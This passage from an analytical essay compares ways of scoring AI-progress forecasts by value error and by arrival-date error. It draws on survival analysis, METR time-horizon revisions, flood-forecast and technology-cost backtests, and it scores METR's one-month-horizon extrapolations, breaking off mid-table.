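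If the forecaster gave probabilities, the scorer can instead grade the chance of arrival by today. Suppose the quantity has not climbed 6 doublings by month 24. A forecaster who gave that an 80% chance gets a squared error of 0.8², or 0.64, while one who gave it 30% gets 0.09. Every milestone counts, whether reached or not, so neither selection effect arises. The scorer has to fix the grading date in advance, since a few months either way can reverse the result. The method works poorly for forecasts that give only a single date, because if the milestone is still unreached on the grading date, a forecast of arrival yesterday and a forecast of arrival three years ago get the same error. Grading every month up to today and adding up the errors gives the earlier forecast a larger total, and amounts to the continuous ranked probability score with today as its last date.

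Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study, offers scores that combine exact and censored dates. One of them takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what the scorer has observed:

score = log₂(probability given to the month of arrival), if the milestone has arrived

score = log₂(probability given to no arrival by now), if it has not

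If a milestone still has not been reached in month 24, a forecaster who gave that outcome a 60% chance scores −0.74 and one who gave it a 30% chance scores −1.74, where higher scores are better. If the milestone was reached in month 20, each forecaster's score depends on the probability they gave to its being reached in that month.

Another survival method gives extra weight to the arrivals the scorer could see. Suppose half the forecasts have been running for one year and half for three. Only the older half can include arrivals from the second and third years, so each of those arrivals counts twice. This method assumes that recent milestones take about as long as older ones did, which is false if progress is speeding up.

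Standard survival methods, including these two, assume that the reason for the censoring is unrelated to the arrival date. This assumption holds when a study ends on a date fixed beforehand, but it fails when a tester stops measuring because systems have become too good for the test, since the records then end just as progress is fastest.

Censoring also affects METR's measurements of how long tasks take people. If a professional gives up on a task after six hours, we know only that it would have taken that person longer than six hours. METR averages only the successful attempts. In the METR note on limitations, Kwa explains that METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but concedes that survival analysis would increase the measured task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, with AI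 writing nearly all the code, and found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

The remaining remedy is to replace the milestone with the level reached so far. In month 24 the quantity has climbed 4 doublings, which the forecaster expected in month 16, so the pace ratio is 16/24, or 0.67. A scorer can calculate this ratio whenever there is a measurement, as long as the forecast line passes through the current level. The ratio is accurate only if the starting level is right, and using it to judge the original milestone assumes that the pace will hold. In this example the pace does hold. The forecast wait for the sixth doubling was 24 months, and dividing that by 0.67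 gives the correct month, 36. On a frontier, the ratio drifts down between releases because the level stays the same, then jumps when a better system comes out. Scorers can avoid most of this by calculating the ratio only on release dates.

### New tasks and corrected measurements

A milestone such as an 8-hour time horizon stays fixed only as long as the method of measuring it does. In January, METR (2026) replaced its original set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.0, with version 1.1. METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, repaired or removed tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, moved to different testing software and re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems.

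Multiplying every horizon by the same factor would move the trend line up or down without changing its slope. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit with an evidence cutoff of 12 August, tested whether the new version did this by regressing the logarithm of the new horizon on the logarithm of the old one for seven systems measured with both versions. A constant factor would give a regression slope of 1. The estimated slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a difference of one doubling on the old tasks corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones.

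A stretch like this makes a correct forecast look wrong. Suppose a forecaster predicted 3 doublings in 21 months, the old tasks would have shown 3, and the old and new tasks give the same starting level. On the new tasks, the quantity doubles 3.6 times in 21 months and reaches 3 doublings after 17.4 months. The forecast appears to be 0.6 doublings too low and 3.6 months too late. Restating the starting level on the new tasks does not help, because the distance between the starting level and the later one has changed.

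The comparison covers only seven systems, and the interval only just excludes 1. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, so the result doesn't depend on any single system. But Costa calculates that if the true slope were 1.206, a comparison of this size would detect the difference from 1 only 63% of the time, and that detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems. His regression also assumes that the old horizons contain no errors. Errors in them would, on their own, make the fitted slope too shallow, but the two versions share many tasks, and errors common to both would counteract this.

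METR's own trend estimates also suggest a stretch, but a smaller one. Applying Costa's slope to the 207-day doubling time from 2025 would give 172 days. Poleg, who uses METR's later results file, gives METR's fitted doubling time for all years as about 188 days. The later file also includes newer systems, so the new tasks may not explain the whole difference.

A revision can also look like a constant shift on one scale but not on another. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On a log-odds scale, which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%, the slope was 0.976, close to the 1 that a constant shift would give. On the logarithm of the percentage score, it was 1.984. A forecaster who extrapolates test scores therefore has to name both the scale and the test version before anyone can convert the forecast to a new test.

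Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme, so a scorer can seldom use another organisation's measurements to tell whether AI systems changed or METR's method did. Costa recommends that testers plan for revisions by running the same systems, chosen from across the whole range of ability, on both the old and new versions of a test.

Measurements can change even when the tasks stay the same. According to the log on its tracker, METR corrected a mistake in regularization on 3 March 2026. Regularization is a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, as METR reported that month in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. A 20% cut is log₂ 0.8, or −0.32 doublings. The table converts this cut and the two largest effects in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis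 into months at two doubling times.

| Change in measured horizons | Size in doublings | Months if the trend doubles every 7 months | Months if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's correction (up to 20% lower) | 0.32 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Counting failed human attempts (28–47% higher) | 0.36 to 0.56 | 2.5 to 3.9 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| Human times all wrong by the typical difference between people (a factor of 2.3) | 1.2 | 8.4 | 4.8 |

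These conversions assume that the whole line moves. The March correction mainly affected recent systems, so it also made the line slightly shallower. If the newest system lost the full 20% and systems two years older lost nothing, a doubling time of 4 months would become 4.2 months, and a milestone four doublings above the newest system's original value would move from 16 months away to just over 18.

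A small correction can also mean that a milestone had not been reached after all. If the best system had a horizon of 8.5 hours and the correction cut it to 6.8, that system no longer meets an 8-hour milestone, and the arrival date moves to the next release that does. Scorers can limit this problem by stating beforehand whether they will use the first published measurements or the latest revisions.

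### When systems outgrow the tasks

To measure a system's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the system usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. By February 2026 it was running out of hard tasks, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even version 1.1 of its task suite nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the system solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit on its horizon. He concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months could be a statistical artifact.

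In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing a report in The Decoder, says that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR now warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A measure's ceiling censors high values, leaving only a lower bound. If "at least 16 hours" is correct, a forecast of 8 hours for that date was at least one doubling too low. A forecast of 64 hours was at most two doublings too high, and it may have been too low. The bound alone is not enough to tell which forecast was closer.

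A scorer can still grade forecasts of when systems would reach lower levels, such as an 8-hour horizon, even though the horizon of the best system is unknown. The central estimates put the arrival of an 8-hour horizon in February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, because the previous leader, GPT-5.2, had about half that model's horizon. A stricter scorer could require the whole 95% interval to lie above 8 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to the tracker on 8 May, meets that condition. The two rules give dates about three months apart, whereas the interval for Claude Mythos Preview's horizon spans 2.7 doublings, or 11 months of progress at a 4-month doubling time.

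The date score also fails for levels above the ceiling. Version 1.1 cannot show that a system has reached 167 hours, the working month that Kwa and colleagues chose as their milestone. A scorer who treats the missing record as proof that no system has reached the milestone would report a false lower bound on the arrival date, and the forecast would look overdue merely because the tasks are too short. Standard survival scores would not fix this, because it was the systems' improvement that ended the measurements.

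METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, adds much longer tasks, so scorers can measure higher levels of performance. Those measurements may be less certain, because Newsroom America reports that the human times for many of these tasks are estimates. The update also tests judgement. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another test, the systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters who extrapolated the old horizon were predicting success on tasks that a computer can check, so results on judgement tasks don't show whether their forecasts were right.

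Defining a milestone by a reference system instead of a number of hours can preserve its meaning after such a change. For example, "the first system to outperform GPT-5" keeps its meaning if a tester runs both systems on the new tasks, and its date stays the same if the old and new tasks rank systems in the same order. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a higher benchmark score is some evidence that one system is better than another, but that no available scale shows by how much. If he is right, value errors lose more of their meaning than arrival dates do, because a date depends only on which systems are above the milestone. However, if one system is better at coding and another at judgement, adding judgement tasks can reverse their ranking and change which release counts as the arrival.

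## Backtests in economics, hydrology and technology

Economists and hydrologists measured the horizontal gap between curves long before anyone extrapolated AI benchmarks, and some scored the same forecasts on both values and timing. Those forecasts were of inflation and floods, which rise and fall, so the horizontal gap is harder to define than it is for a frontier. Technology costs and performance behave more like AI trends, but the comparisons of methods discussed here scored either values or dates, not both.

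### Years between two curves

Pavle Sicherl, an economist in Ljubljana, wanted to express inequality between two groups as a number of years. *A New Measure of Disparities in Development* (Sicherl, 1987) defines the S-time-distance as the time between the dates on which two series reach the same level. If one series is a forecast and the other is what happened, the S-time-distance is the arrival-date error.

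Life expectancy in the European Union shows how different a gap in value and a gap in time can look. In 2010, women's life expectancy at birth was 5.9 years longer than men's, a difference of less than 8%. But men had only just reached the level that women reached in 1983, so Sicherl (2013), in *Gender Differences in Life Expectancy in the EU*, calculates a time distance of 27 years.

The time distance is large because life expectancy rises slowly. Women's life expectancy took 4.6 years on average to rise by one year. Sicherl calls this waiting time the S-time-step. It is one divided by the slope, so it is the counterpart of a doubling time on a log scale. Multiplying the vertical gap of 5.9 years of life expectancy by 4.6 gives 27 years, which agrees with the time distance he read directly from the data.

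Across EU countries, the vertical gap between women's and men's life expectancy ranges from 3.7 years in the Netherlands to 11.2 in Lithuania, and the time distance ranges from 16 years to more than 50. The upper time distance is censored because the records start in 1960. If men's life expectancy in 2010 was still below women's in 1960, the lag is known only to exceed 50 years.

The two gaps can also move in opposite directions. Sicherl compared the hourly earnings of men and women in Finnish manufacturing, adjusted for inflation.

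| | 1976 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Women's hourly earnings (1970 prices) | 5.37 | 5.63 |
| Men's hourly earnings (1970 prices) | 7.37 | 7.38 |
| Men's lead over women | 37% | 31% |
| Year in which men had earned what women earned now | 1969 | 1970 |
| Time distance | 7 years | 11 years |

Over those five years, the percentage gap between women's and men's earnings narrowed, but the time distance grew. The percentage gap narrowed because women's earnings grew slowly while men's had stopped growing. The time distance grew by more than four years because women's earnings rose only as much as men's had risen in less than one year around 1970.

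When a trend bends, the conversion needs the average slope between the two arrival dates, as the same figures show. Men's earnings grew by about 2.5% a year on average between 1970 and 1981, and dividing the 1981 gap by that rate gives the correct lag of 11 years. Their growth from 1976 to 1981 was close to zero, and dividing by that rate would give a lag of about 1,000 years.

Sicherl also distinguishes the 11 years since men earned what women earned in 1981 from the time it would take women to earn what men earned that year. The second gap depends on how fast women's earnings grow after 1981. At 1.3% a year, his estimate of their recent trend, it would be about 21 years. A single vertical gap therefore corresponds to two different time gaps, one for each line's slope, as the two versions of the conversion formula imply.

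Slowing growth had a similar effect on a much faster series. In 1999 Sicherl reported that Slovenia's lag behind Finland in Internet hosts per 10,000 people had grown from 3 years at the end of 1996 to nearly 5 years by August 1999, because Slovenia's growth slowed after the middle of 1997. Slovenia took those 32 months to make the same rise that Finland had made in little more than eight. With Finland's history as the forecast for Slovenia, the pace ratio for that period would have been about a quarter.

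These studies compare populations or countries, so they don't test any forecasting method. They do confirm on real data that vertical and horizontal gaps can differ greatly in size and change in opposite directions.

### Inflation forecasts

In a 1997 paper that Sicherl quotes, Clive Granger and Yongil Jeon credited him with the time-distance measure and called it "intuitively clear, readily measurable, and in transparent units". Their 2003 paper, *A time-distance criterion for evaluating forecasting models*, proposed using it to judge forecasting models, and a companion paper tried it on US inflation.

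According to its abstract, *Comparing forecasts of inflation using time distance* compares a model that uses only past inflation, one that uses a leading indicator, one that combines the two specifications, and a bivariate model, which treats two series together. The simple model based on the latest inflation figure had the lowest mean squared error, but the leading-indicator models did better on time distance. Both results held under standard procedures and under the bootstrap reality check, which resamples the data to test whether the best of several models could have come first by luck.

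The abstract gives the ranking but not the sizes of the errors. The journal's next issue carried a one-page correction, Granger and Jeon (2003), *Corrigendum to "Comparing forecasts of inflation using time distance"*, which is worth reading alongside the paper for anyone who relies on the details. The result is evidence that the two scores can rank real forecasting models differently, but it doesn't show how often or by how much.

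An invented example shows one way such a reversal can happen. Inflation climbs from 2% to 6% and then falls back. One forecaster always predicts the last observed value, while another follows a leading indicator that turns at the right time but exaggerates every swing.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual inflation (%) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
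| Forecast that repeats the last value | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Forecast with exaggerated swings | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The repeated value is always off by one percentage point, so its mean squared error is 1, compared with 1.5 for the exaggerated forecast. But the repeated value reaches every level one quarter late, while the exaggerated forecast's timing is off by half a quarter on average and it peaks in the right quarter. A central bank that wants to know when inflation will change direction should prefer the exaggerated forecast.

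This kind of reversal depends on the turning point. On a steadily rising trend, repeating the last value is always too low and too late, so the inflation result is weak evidence of how often the scores would disagree on an AI trend.

A series that rises and falls can also cross the same threshold more than once, which makes the arrival-date error harder to define. In the example, inflation passes 4% in quarter 3 and again in quarter 7, so a scorer has to decide which of the forecast's two crossings corresponds to which actual crossing. Pairing each forecast crossing with the nearest actual one in time can match a rise with a fall. Hydrologists faced this problem with floods and devised a more careful way to pair the points.

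### How Series Distance compares two floods

*Series distance* (Ehret and Zehe, 2011) opens with an imagined meeting after a flood, where two people judge the same forecast hydrograph, a curve of a river's flow over time, by different errors. The head of the dike defence team complains that too many people filled sandbags because the forecast peak was too high. The reservoir operator is satisfied with the timing of the rise but complains of having kept space free in vain because the forecast flood lasted too long.

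The usual score is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared vertical gap between the forecast and observed curves. Ehret and Zehe tested it on an artificial flood, a triangle that lasts 17 hours and peaks at 100 cubic metres per second. Shifting the whole flood by three hours gave an RMSE of 13, and keeping the timing right but making the flood 50% larger gave 12. The two errors therefore score almost the same. This weighting results from the steepness of the flood, not from a decision about how much each error should count.

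The RMSE also stops growing once the shift exceeds the length of the flood, because the two triangles no longer overlap. A forecast that is 20 hours late then scores no worse than one that is 18 hours late. On a rising trend, the vertical gap has no such limit, because the quantity does not return to its starting level.

Series Distance replaces pairs of points at the same time with pairs at the same stage of the flood. The procedure has five steps:

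1. The scorer sets a threshold for the flow and treats each period above it as an event.
2. A forecast event and an observed event match if they overlap in time, or come close enough to satisfy a limit that the scorer sets.
3. After smoothing out small fluctuations, the scorer labels every point as part of a rise or a fall, or as a peak or trough.
4. If one curve has more peaks than the other, the scorer removes the shallowest dents until the numbers agree. Each rise in one curve then has a partner in the other.
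5. The scorer pairs points that lie equally far through matching segments. The point halfway through the observed rise, for instance, goes with the point halfway through the forecast rise. Each pair gives one difference in time and one in flow.

On the artificial flood, shifting the flood changes only the timing error in Series Distance, and resizing it changes only the size error, as long as the two events overlap. If they don't, Series Distance gives neither error and instead counts a missed flood and a false alarm.

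Ehret and Zehe first tried a simpler method that treated, for example, a timing error of one hour as equal to an error of 10% of flow, and paired each point with the nearest one on the other curve. They abandoned it partly because most points on a forecast that was far too low were paired with the bottom of the observed flood, which left the top out of the comparison. Combining the two errors at the outset also hid how much each contributed.

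### Eight forecasts of one flood

For a more realistic test, Ehret and Zehe used a small flood on the river Iller in southern Germany in April 2008. They took eight forecasts from a flood model driven by different weather forecasts, then altered them by about 10% in size or 5 hours in timing to get a wider range of errors. The table lists the forecasts in order of RMSE. The last column gives the threat score, which is the number of correctly forecast floods divided by the total of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms.

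| Forecast | RMSE (m³/s) | Size error, Series Distance (m³/s) | Timing error, Series Distance (hours) | Threat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.0 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 15.2 | 7.5 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15.5 | 18.1 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 17.9 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 22.2 | 6.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 24.1 | 10.6 | 15.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 25.8 | 5.0 | 15.6 | 0.5 |

Forecast 8 has the smallest size error and the largest timing error. It reproduced the shape and height of the main flood well, but at the wrong time. In 17 of the 28 possible pairs among the eight forecasts, counted from the table, the forecast with the smaller size error has the larger timing error.

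This is not strong evidence that value and date scores disagree, because the size error in Series Distance compares points at the same stage of the flood, setting the delay aside, rather than values at a fixed date. The RMSE is much closer to a fixed-date value error. It ranks only 3 of the 28 pairs differently from the timing error, and both measures rank forecast 8 last.

This happens because the flood rose steeply. In forecast 5, the first sharp rise closely resembled the real one but arrived about two hours early. That timing error alone put the two curves far apart vertically at any given hour during the rise. When a curve is steep, a timing error can account for most of the vertical gap at a fixed time.

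Forecast 8 also has a good size score partly because it missed a flood. It did not match the river's smaller second flood, so that flood added no size or timing error to its averages. Forecast 1 matched the second flood but underestimated it, which made its size error larger. A scorer of AI milestones has the same problem when a forecaster predicts that a milestone will never arrive and it does. Leaving that milestone out of the average date error would reward the forecaster for their worst mistake. Ehret and Zehe address this in flood forecasts by reporting misses and false alarms separately.

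Ehret and Zehe also ranked the eight forecasts by eye and added up how many places each numerical ranking differed from theirs. The total was 20 for the RMSE and 26 for the error in the time of the peak. It fell to 3 for a combined score that gave half the weight to the threat score and a quarter each to the size and timing errors. This is weak evidence for the combined score, because Ehret and Zehe chose the weights and also did the ranking by eye, and they describe both as subjective. The forecasts also all concern one flood, and because they were altered, they demonstrate the method but are not a sample of how real forecasts err.

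### Why a straight trend can't be split this way

Series Distance works because floods have recognizable features, such as peaks, that can be matched between the forecast and the observed flow. If a forecast peaks at 80 cubic metres per second in hour 10 and the river peaks at 100 in hour 8, the forecast is two hours late and 20 cubic metres per second too low, and these two errors have different causes.

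Suppose a quantity doubles every year, and a forecast line with the same slope lies half a doubling below the trend on a log chart. Moving the forecast up by half a doubling makes the lines coincide, and so does moving it six months earlier. Because the lines are straight and have no peaks, a reader cannot tell from the chart whether the forecaster misjudged the level or the timing. The value error and the arrival-date error therefore measure the same gap in different units, whereas the two errors in Series Distance measure different gaps.

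An AI frontier has one kind of landmark, the jump that comes with a new system. If a forecaster predicted a jump of two doublings in March and a jump of three came in September, a scorer could report that the jump was six months later and one doubling larger than forecast. This kind of scoring requires forecasts of particular releases, which extrapolating a trend line does not provide.

*Disentangling timing and amplitude errors in streamflow simulations* (Seibert, Ehret and Zehe, 2016) uses a revised version of Series Distance to put uncertainty ranges around simulated river flows. This version sets how many small rises and falls to merge by searching for the best overall match. The paper tests the method on six years of data from a small alpine catchment, with one set of ranges built from past vertical errors only and another from past errors in both size and time.

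The ranges from vertical errors alone were narrower and performed better statistically. Seibert and colleagues attribute this to timing errors spreading each simulated value forwards and backwards in time, which widens the range around it. Whether the extra information is worth the wider range depends on how large the timing errors are at the site. The researchers still found the separate errors useful for diagnosis, because errors differed substantially between rising water, falling water and low flow, and a single score hides this. For example, if a simulated rise is the right size but always comes too early, the model may be moving water down the river too fast.

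The danger of counting the same mistakes twice is greater for a trend forecast. A forecaster might widen the range around a straight trend line to account for past value errors, then widen it again for past arrival-date errors, even though both measure the same mistakes.

### Technology forecasts scored by value

The best-known comparison of methods for forecasting technology costs scored only value errors. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on the costs and production volumes of 62 technologies. They made each forecast from a past date and measured its error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, gave the best forecasts, followed closely by a generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls at a constant rate over time.

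The two rules perform similarly because production tends to grow exponentially. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, which is 0.32 halvings, and production doubles every two years. Cost then falls by 0.16 halvings a year, and both rules predict the same straight line on a log scale. Their predictions differ only when the growth rate of production changes.

If cumulative production slows to one doubling every four years and cost continues to follow Wright's law, cost falls by 0.8 halvings in the next ten years. The generalised Moore's law predicts 1.6 halvings, so its value error is 0.8 halvings and its predicted cost is 43% too low. The forecast also reaches the actual year-10 cost in year 5, which is five years too early (the value error divided by the forecast's slope). Wright's law makes neither error if the forecaster knows future production. In practice,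 the forecaster has to predict production too, and any error in that prediction shifts the predicted date.

Scoring by date probably would not have changed the order of the two rules in Nagy and colleagues' comparison for most individual technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* found that the two rules' errors usually have the same sign, and two forecasts on the same side of the truth keep their order under both scores unless their lines cross. The order could more easily change in an average across technologies, because scoring by date gives slow technologies more weight, which can erase a narrow lead in average value error.

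The same value error becomes a larger arrival-date error when a technology improves more slowly. The table shows this by using the slopes that Farmer and Lafond report for individual technologies to convert a value error of a tenth of a doubling into time. It counts a halving of cost as a doubling and also includes an AI trend that doubles every 4 months.

| Trend | Slope (doublings a year) | Timing error from a tenth of a doubling |
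|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.14 | 8.6 months |
| Transistors | 0.72 | 1.7 months |
| AI trend that doubles every 4 months | 3 | 12 days |

If one rule beats another by a tenth of a doubling on solar modules and loses by the same amount on transistors, the two tie on value. On dates, the first rule wins by almost nine months on solar modules and loses by less than two months on transistors.

The last row also limits what these comparisons can show about AI. Most of the technologies improved far more slowly than the AI measures that forecasters now extrapolate, so differences between methods of months or years for solar modules could be days or weeks for an AI trend. A fast-growing measure can also double many times before anyone notices that its growth rate has changed, and slow cost series contain few examples of this.

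### Technology forecasts scored by date

Date errors are a more natural score for forecasts of military aircraft, because a fighter has a top speed, a range, a rate of climb and other characteristics, with no single number to use as its value. Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2006), in *Predicting U.S. jet fighter aircraft introductions from 1944 to 1982*, compared two ways of predicting when an aircraft with given characteristics would appear, and scored both by their errors in years.

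One of the methods was regression, which can fit the dates of past aircraft to their characteristics and read off a date for a new one. The other was technology forecasting with data envelopment analysis, which starts from the best aircraft available at a given time. An aircraft is on this frontier if no weighted combination of the others does better than it. The forecaster calculates how far older aircraft have fallen behind the later frontier and derives a yearly rate of improvement from that. The predicted date for a more advanced aircraft then depends on how far it lies beyond the frontier:

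years until introduction = log(lead over the frontier) / log(yearly improvement factor)

The method divides a vertical gap by a slope. If a hypothetical planned aircraft is 30% beyond the frontier and the frontier advances by 4% a year, the method puts the aircraft 6.7 years away. At 3% a year, the wait is 8.9 years. When the rate of improvement is low, the predicted date depends strongly on the estimate of that rate.

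Scoring by date measures every error in years, so the scorer does not have to combine errors in speed with errors in range. The forecasting method still has to weigh these characteristics against each other, so the choice of weights affects the predicted date. Scoring by date would have the same advantage for AI systems that differ in coding, mathematics and other skills.

However, aircraft that entered service are a selected sample. Abandoned designs have no introduction date, so a test on introduced aircraft measures how well a method predicts arrival dates for designs that do enter service. The comparison also can't be combined with Nagy and colleagues' work to show whether value and date scores agree, because the two studies tested different methods on different technologies.

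Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, graded forecasts from many sources against what happened. Only two of the nine forecast attributes they examined had a statistically significant effect on accuracy: the method and the time horizon. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Forecasts were about as likely to place an event too early as too late.

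Experts, however, had the most forecasts whose events happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur and quantitative methods at predicting when. The two findings may be connected, because a method whose boldest forecasts never come true can still have a low average timing error. A fair comparison would also need the share of each method's forecasts that came true, much as Ehret and Zehe count missed floods separately from late ones.

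## Backtests of AI trend extrapolations

The time-horizon study of March 2025 forecast when AI systems would complete tasks that take people a month. Its central date is late 2029, but later measurements already make it possible to score the trend lines behind the forecast by both value and date. The scores and conversions below are original calculations unless the text names a source.

### METR's forecast of a one-month horizon

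In the first version of the study, METR estimated a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249. A later version, which included o3, gave the 207 days used so far. The most capable system in the first version was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025 and which had a horizon of 59 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is 7.4 doublings longer, so extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release with the 212-day doubling time gives June 2029. METR's central date was a few months later because its fitted line ran below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. Its 80% interval for the date ran from late 2028 to early 2031.

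METR tested how far errors in the data could move this date by randomly altering the data 10,000 times for each source of error and recalculating the date each time. Several of these tests used the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others drop out.

| Source of error | What METR varied |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Which tasks were in the sample |
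| Luck in single attempts | Which of each system's attempts counted |
| Choice of systems | Which AI systems were in the trend |
| Method | Ten combinations of settings for weighting the tasks and fitting the curves |
| Human times | Every task's length, multiplied by a random factor that matched the observed spread of human times |

METR then combined these sources into an overall distribution of dates, and did the same for a trend fitted only to systems from 2024 and 2025. The choice of tasks and luck in single attempts contributed most of the uncertainty. The 80% interval is only about two years wide because METR assigned little probability to a doubling time much longer than eight months. For the 2024–2025 trend, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028, but METR had much less confidence in that trend because it was fitted to only six systems.

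Random changes to the data don't reveal errors that push every measurement the same way. METR normally counts each attempt as a success or a failure. When it gave partial credit instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose to nearly two hours. This increase of about one doubling would bring the one-month milestone forward by about seven months if the slope stayed the same. METR thought partial credit overstated the horizons of recent systems and probably the slope too.

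The two-year interval also leaves out future changes in the growth rate and differences between METR's tasks and real work. METR attributed most of its uncertainty to these two factors, so the interval describes uncertainty about the past trend and was, by METR's own account, too narrow as a forecast interval.

The study did include one test on older data. METR had first measured nine systems from 2023 and 2024. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet added, the trend from 2023 onwards had a doubling time of 191 days. METR then wrote very short tasks that could measure GPT-2 and GPT-3, and found a doubling time of 212 days for the whole period since 2019. Over the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, those two rates differ by only 0.8 doublings. This is a backtest in reverse, since it predicts the past from later data. It supports the claim that growth had been roughly steady, but doesn't show whether growth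 will stay steady, which a forecaster needs to know.

### Kwa's view of what mattered

About nine months after the study came out, Kwa said it had done well on its long-run slope, which he put at one doubling every six to seven months, and on its date for a one-month horizon, which he gave as 2030. He considered both more important than the horizon of any one system.

For a milestone that far away, the slope matters much more than the starting level, as the study calculated. Kwa also argued that errors in the oldest measurements hardly matter, because the slope would be similar whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

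A straight line from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a doubling time of 172 days if GPT-2's time horizon was half a second, and 216 days if it was three seconds. The projected date for a one-month horizon is about 11 months later in the second case. METR's regression included 11 systems, so the uncertainty in GPT-2's horizon had less influence on its trend.

Kwa relayed an objection from Tom Cunningham about METR's longer tasks. Most of these have only estimated human completion times, because no one had completed them under test conditions. If the estimates are consistently too long or too short, METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. Such an error affects the recent slope, so Kwa's argument that the level matters less does not answer the objection.

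Kwa himself questioned what a horizon of months or years would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. A forecaster could correctly predict when AI systems will reach a one-month horizon on METR's tasks and still be wrong about when they can do a month of ordinary work.

The slope that Kwa singled out was also the part of the forecast that was least accurate in the following months. In the same note, he wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold since the study, which is 2.6 doublings in nine months, or one every three and a half months. A forecast for those nine months based on the long-run slope would have been far too low, though nine months of fast growth do not refute a long-run trend.

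### Scoring the two lines

Both of METR's lines can be scored from the same starting point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes. The slow line doubles every 212 days. The fast line has two reasonable doubling times. METR measured 104 days on systems from 2024 alone, but the midpoint of its date range for the 2024–2025 trend is around August 2027, which implies about 120 days from the same start.

Each cell gives the value error in doublings, followed by the arrival-date error for the horizon that the new system reached.

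| New frontier system | Measured horizon | Doubling every 212 days | Doubling every 120 days | Doubling every 104 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 110 minutes | −0.7; 5 months late | −0.5; 2 months late | −0.4; 1 month late |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 minutes | −1.0; 7 months late | 0.0; on time | +0.3; 1 month early |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 719 minutes | −2.0; 14 months late | −0.7; 3 months late | −0.3; 1 month late |

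On 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the slow line was at 183 minutes. It would not have reached 719 minutes until the end of March 2027. Using the later doubling-time estimate of 207 days and a start of 60 minutes gives nearly the same result, 191 minutes, which is 1.9 doublings too low and 13 months late. Converting the gap with the four-month doubling time of recent systems would wrongly give a delay of only eight months.

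The slow line's error would have been larger, about 2.7 doublings or 19 months, if the line had started from METR's fitted trend, which was roughly 0.7 doublings below Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Extending the trend from the latest observation, as Farmer and Lafond advise, therefore makes the error about five months smaller in this case.

The slow line did worst against all three systems on both value and date scores. In most of these comparisons, the two scores had to give the same ranking, because the forecasts were too low and their lines don't cross after the start. The exception is Claude Opus 4.5, where the slow line was too low and the 104-day line too high. The scores would rank those two lines differently only if the horizon doubled every 140 to 158 days. It doubled about every 119 days up to Claude Opus 4.5 and every 96 days up to Claude Opus 4.6.

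The two versions of the fast line are much harder to separate. A single jump in the frontier can even change the sign of the date error. The 104-day line put an 8-hour horizon a month too early and Claude Opus 4.6's 719-minute horizon a month too late, because both levels arrived with the same release.

These comparisons are not exact, because METR measured o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 on its original tasks but Claude Opus 4.6 on the revised ones, and the revision may have stretched the scale. If it stretched differences by a factor of 1.2, as Costa estimated from seven systems, the lines should be stretched by the same factor before scoring.

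| Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 | Errors as measured | Errors after allowing for the stretch |
|---|---|---|
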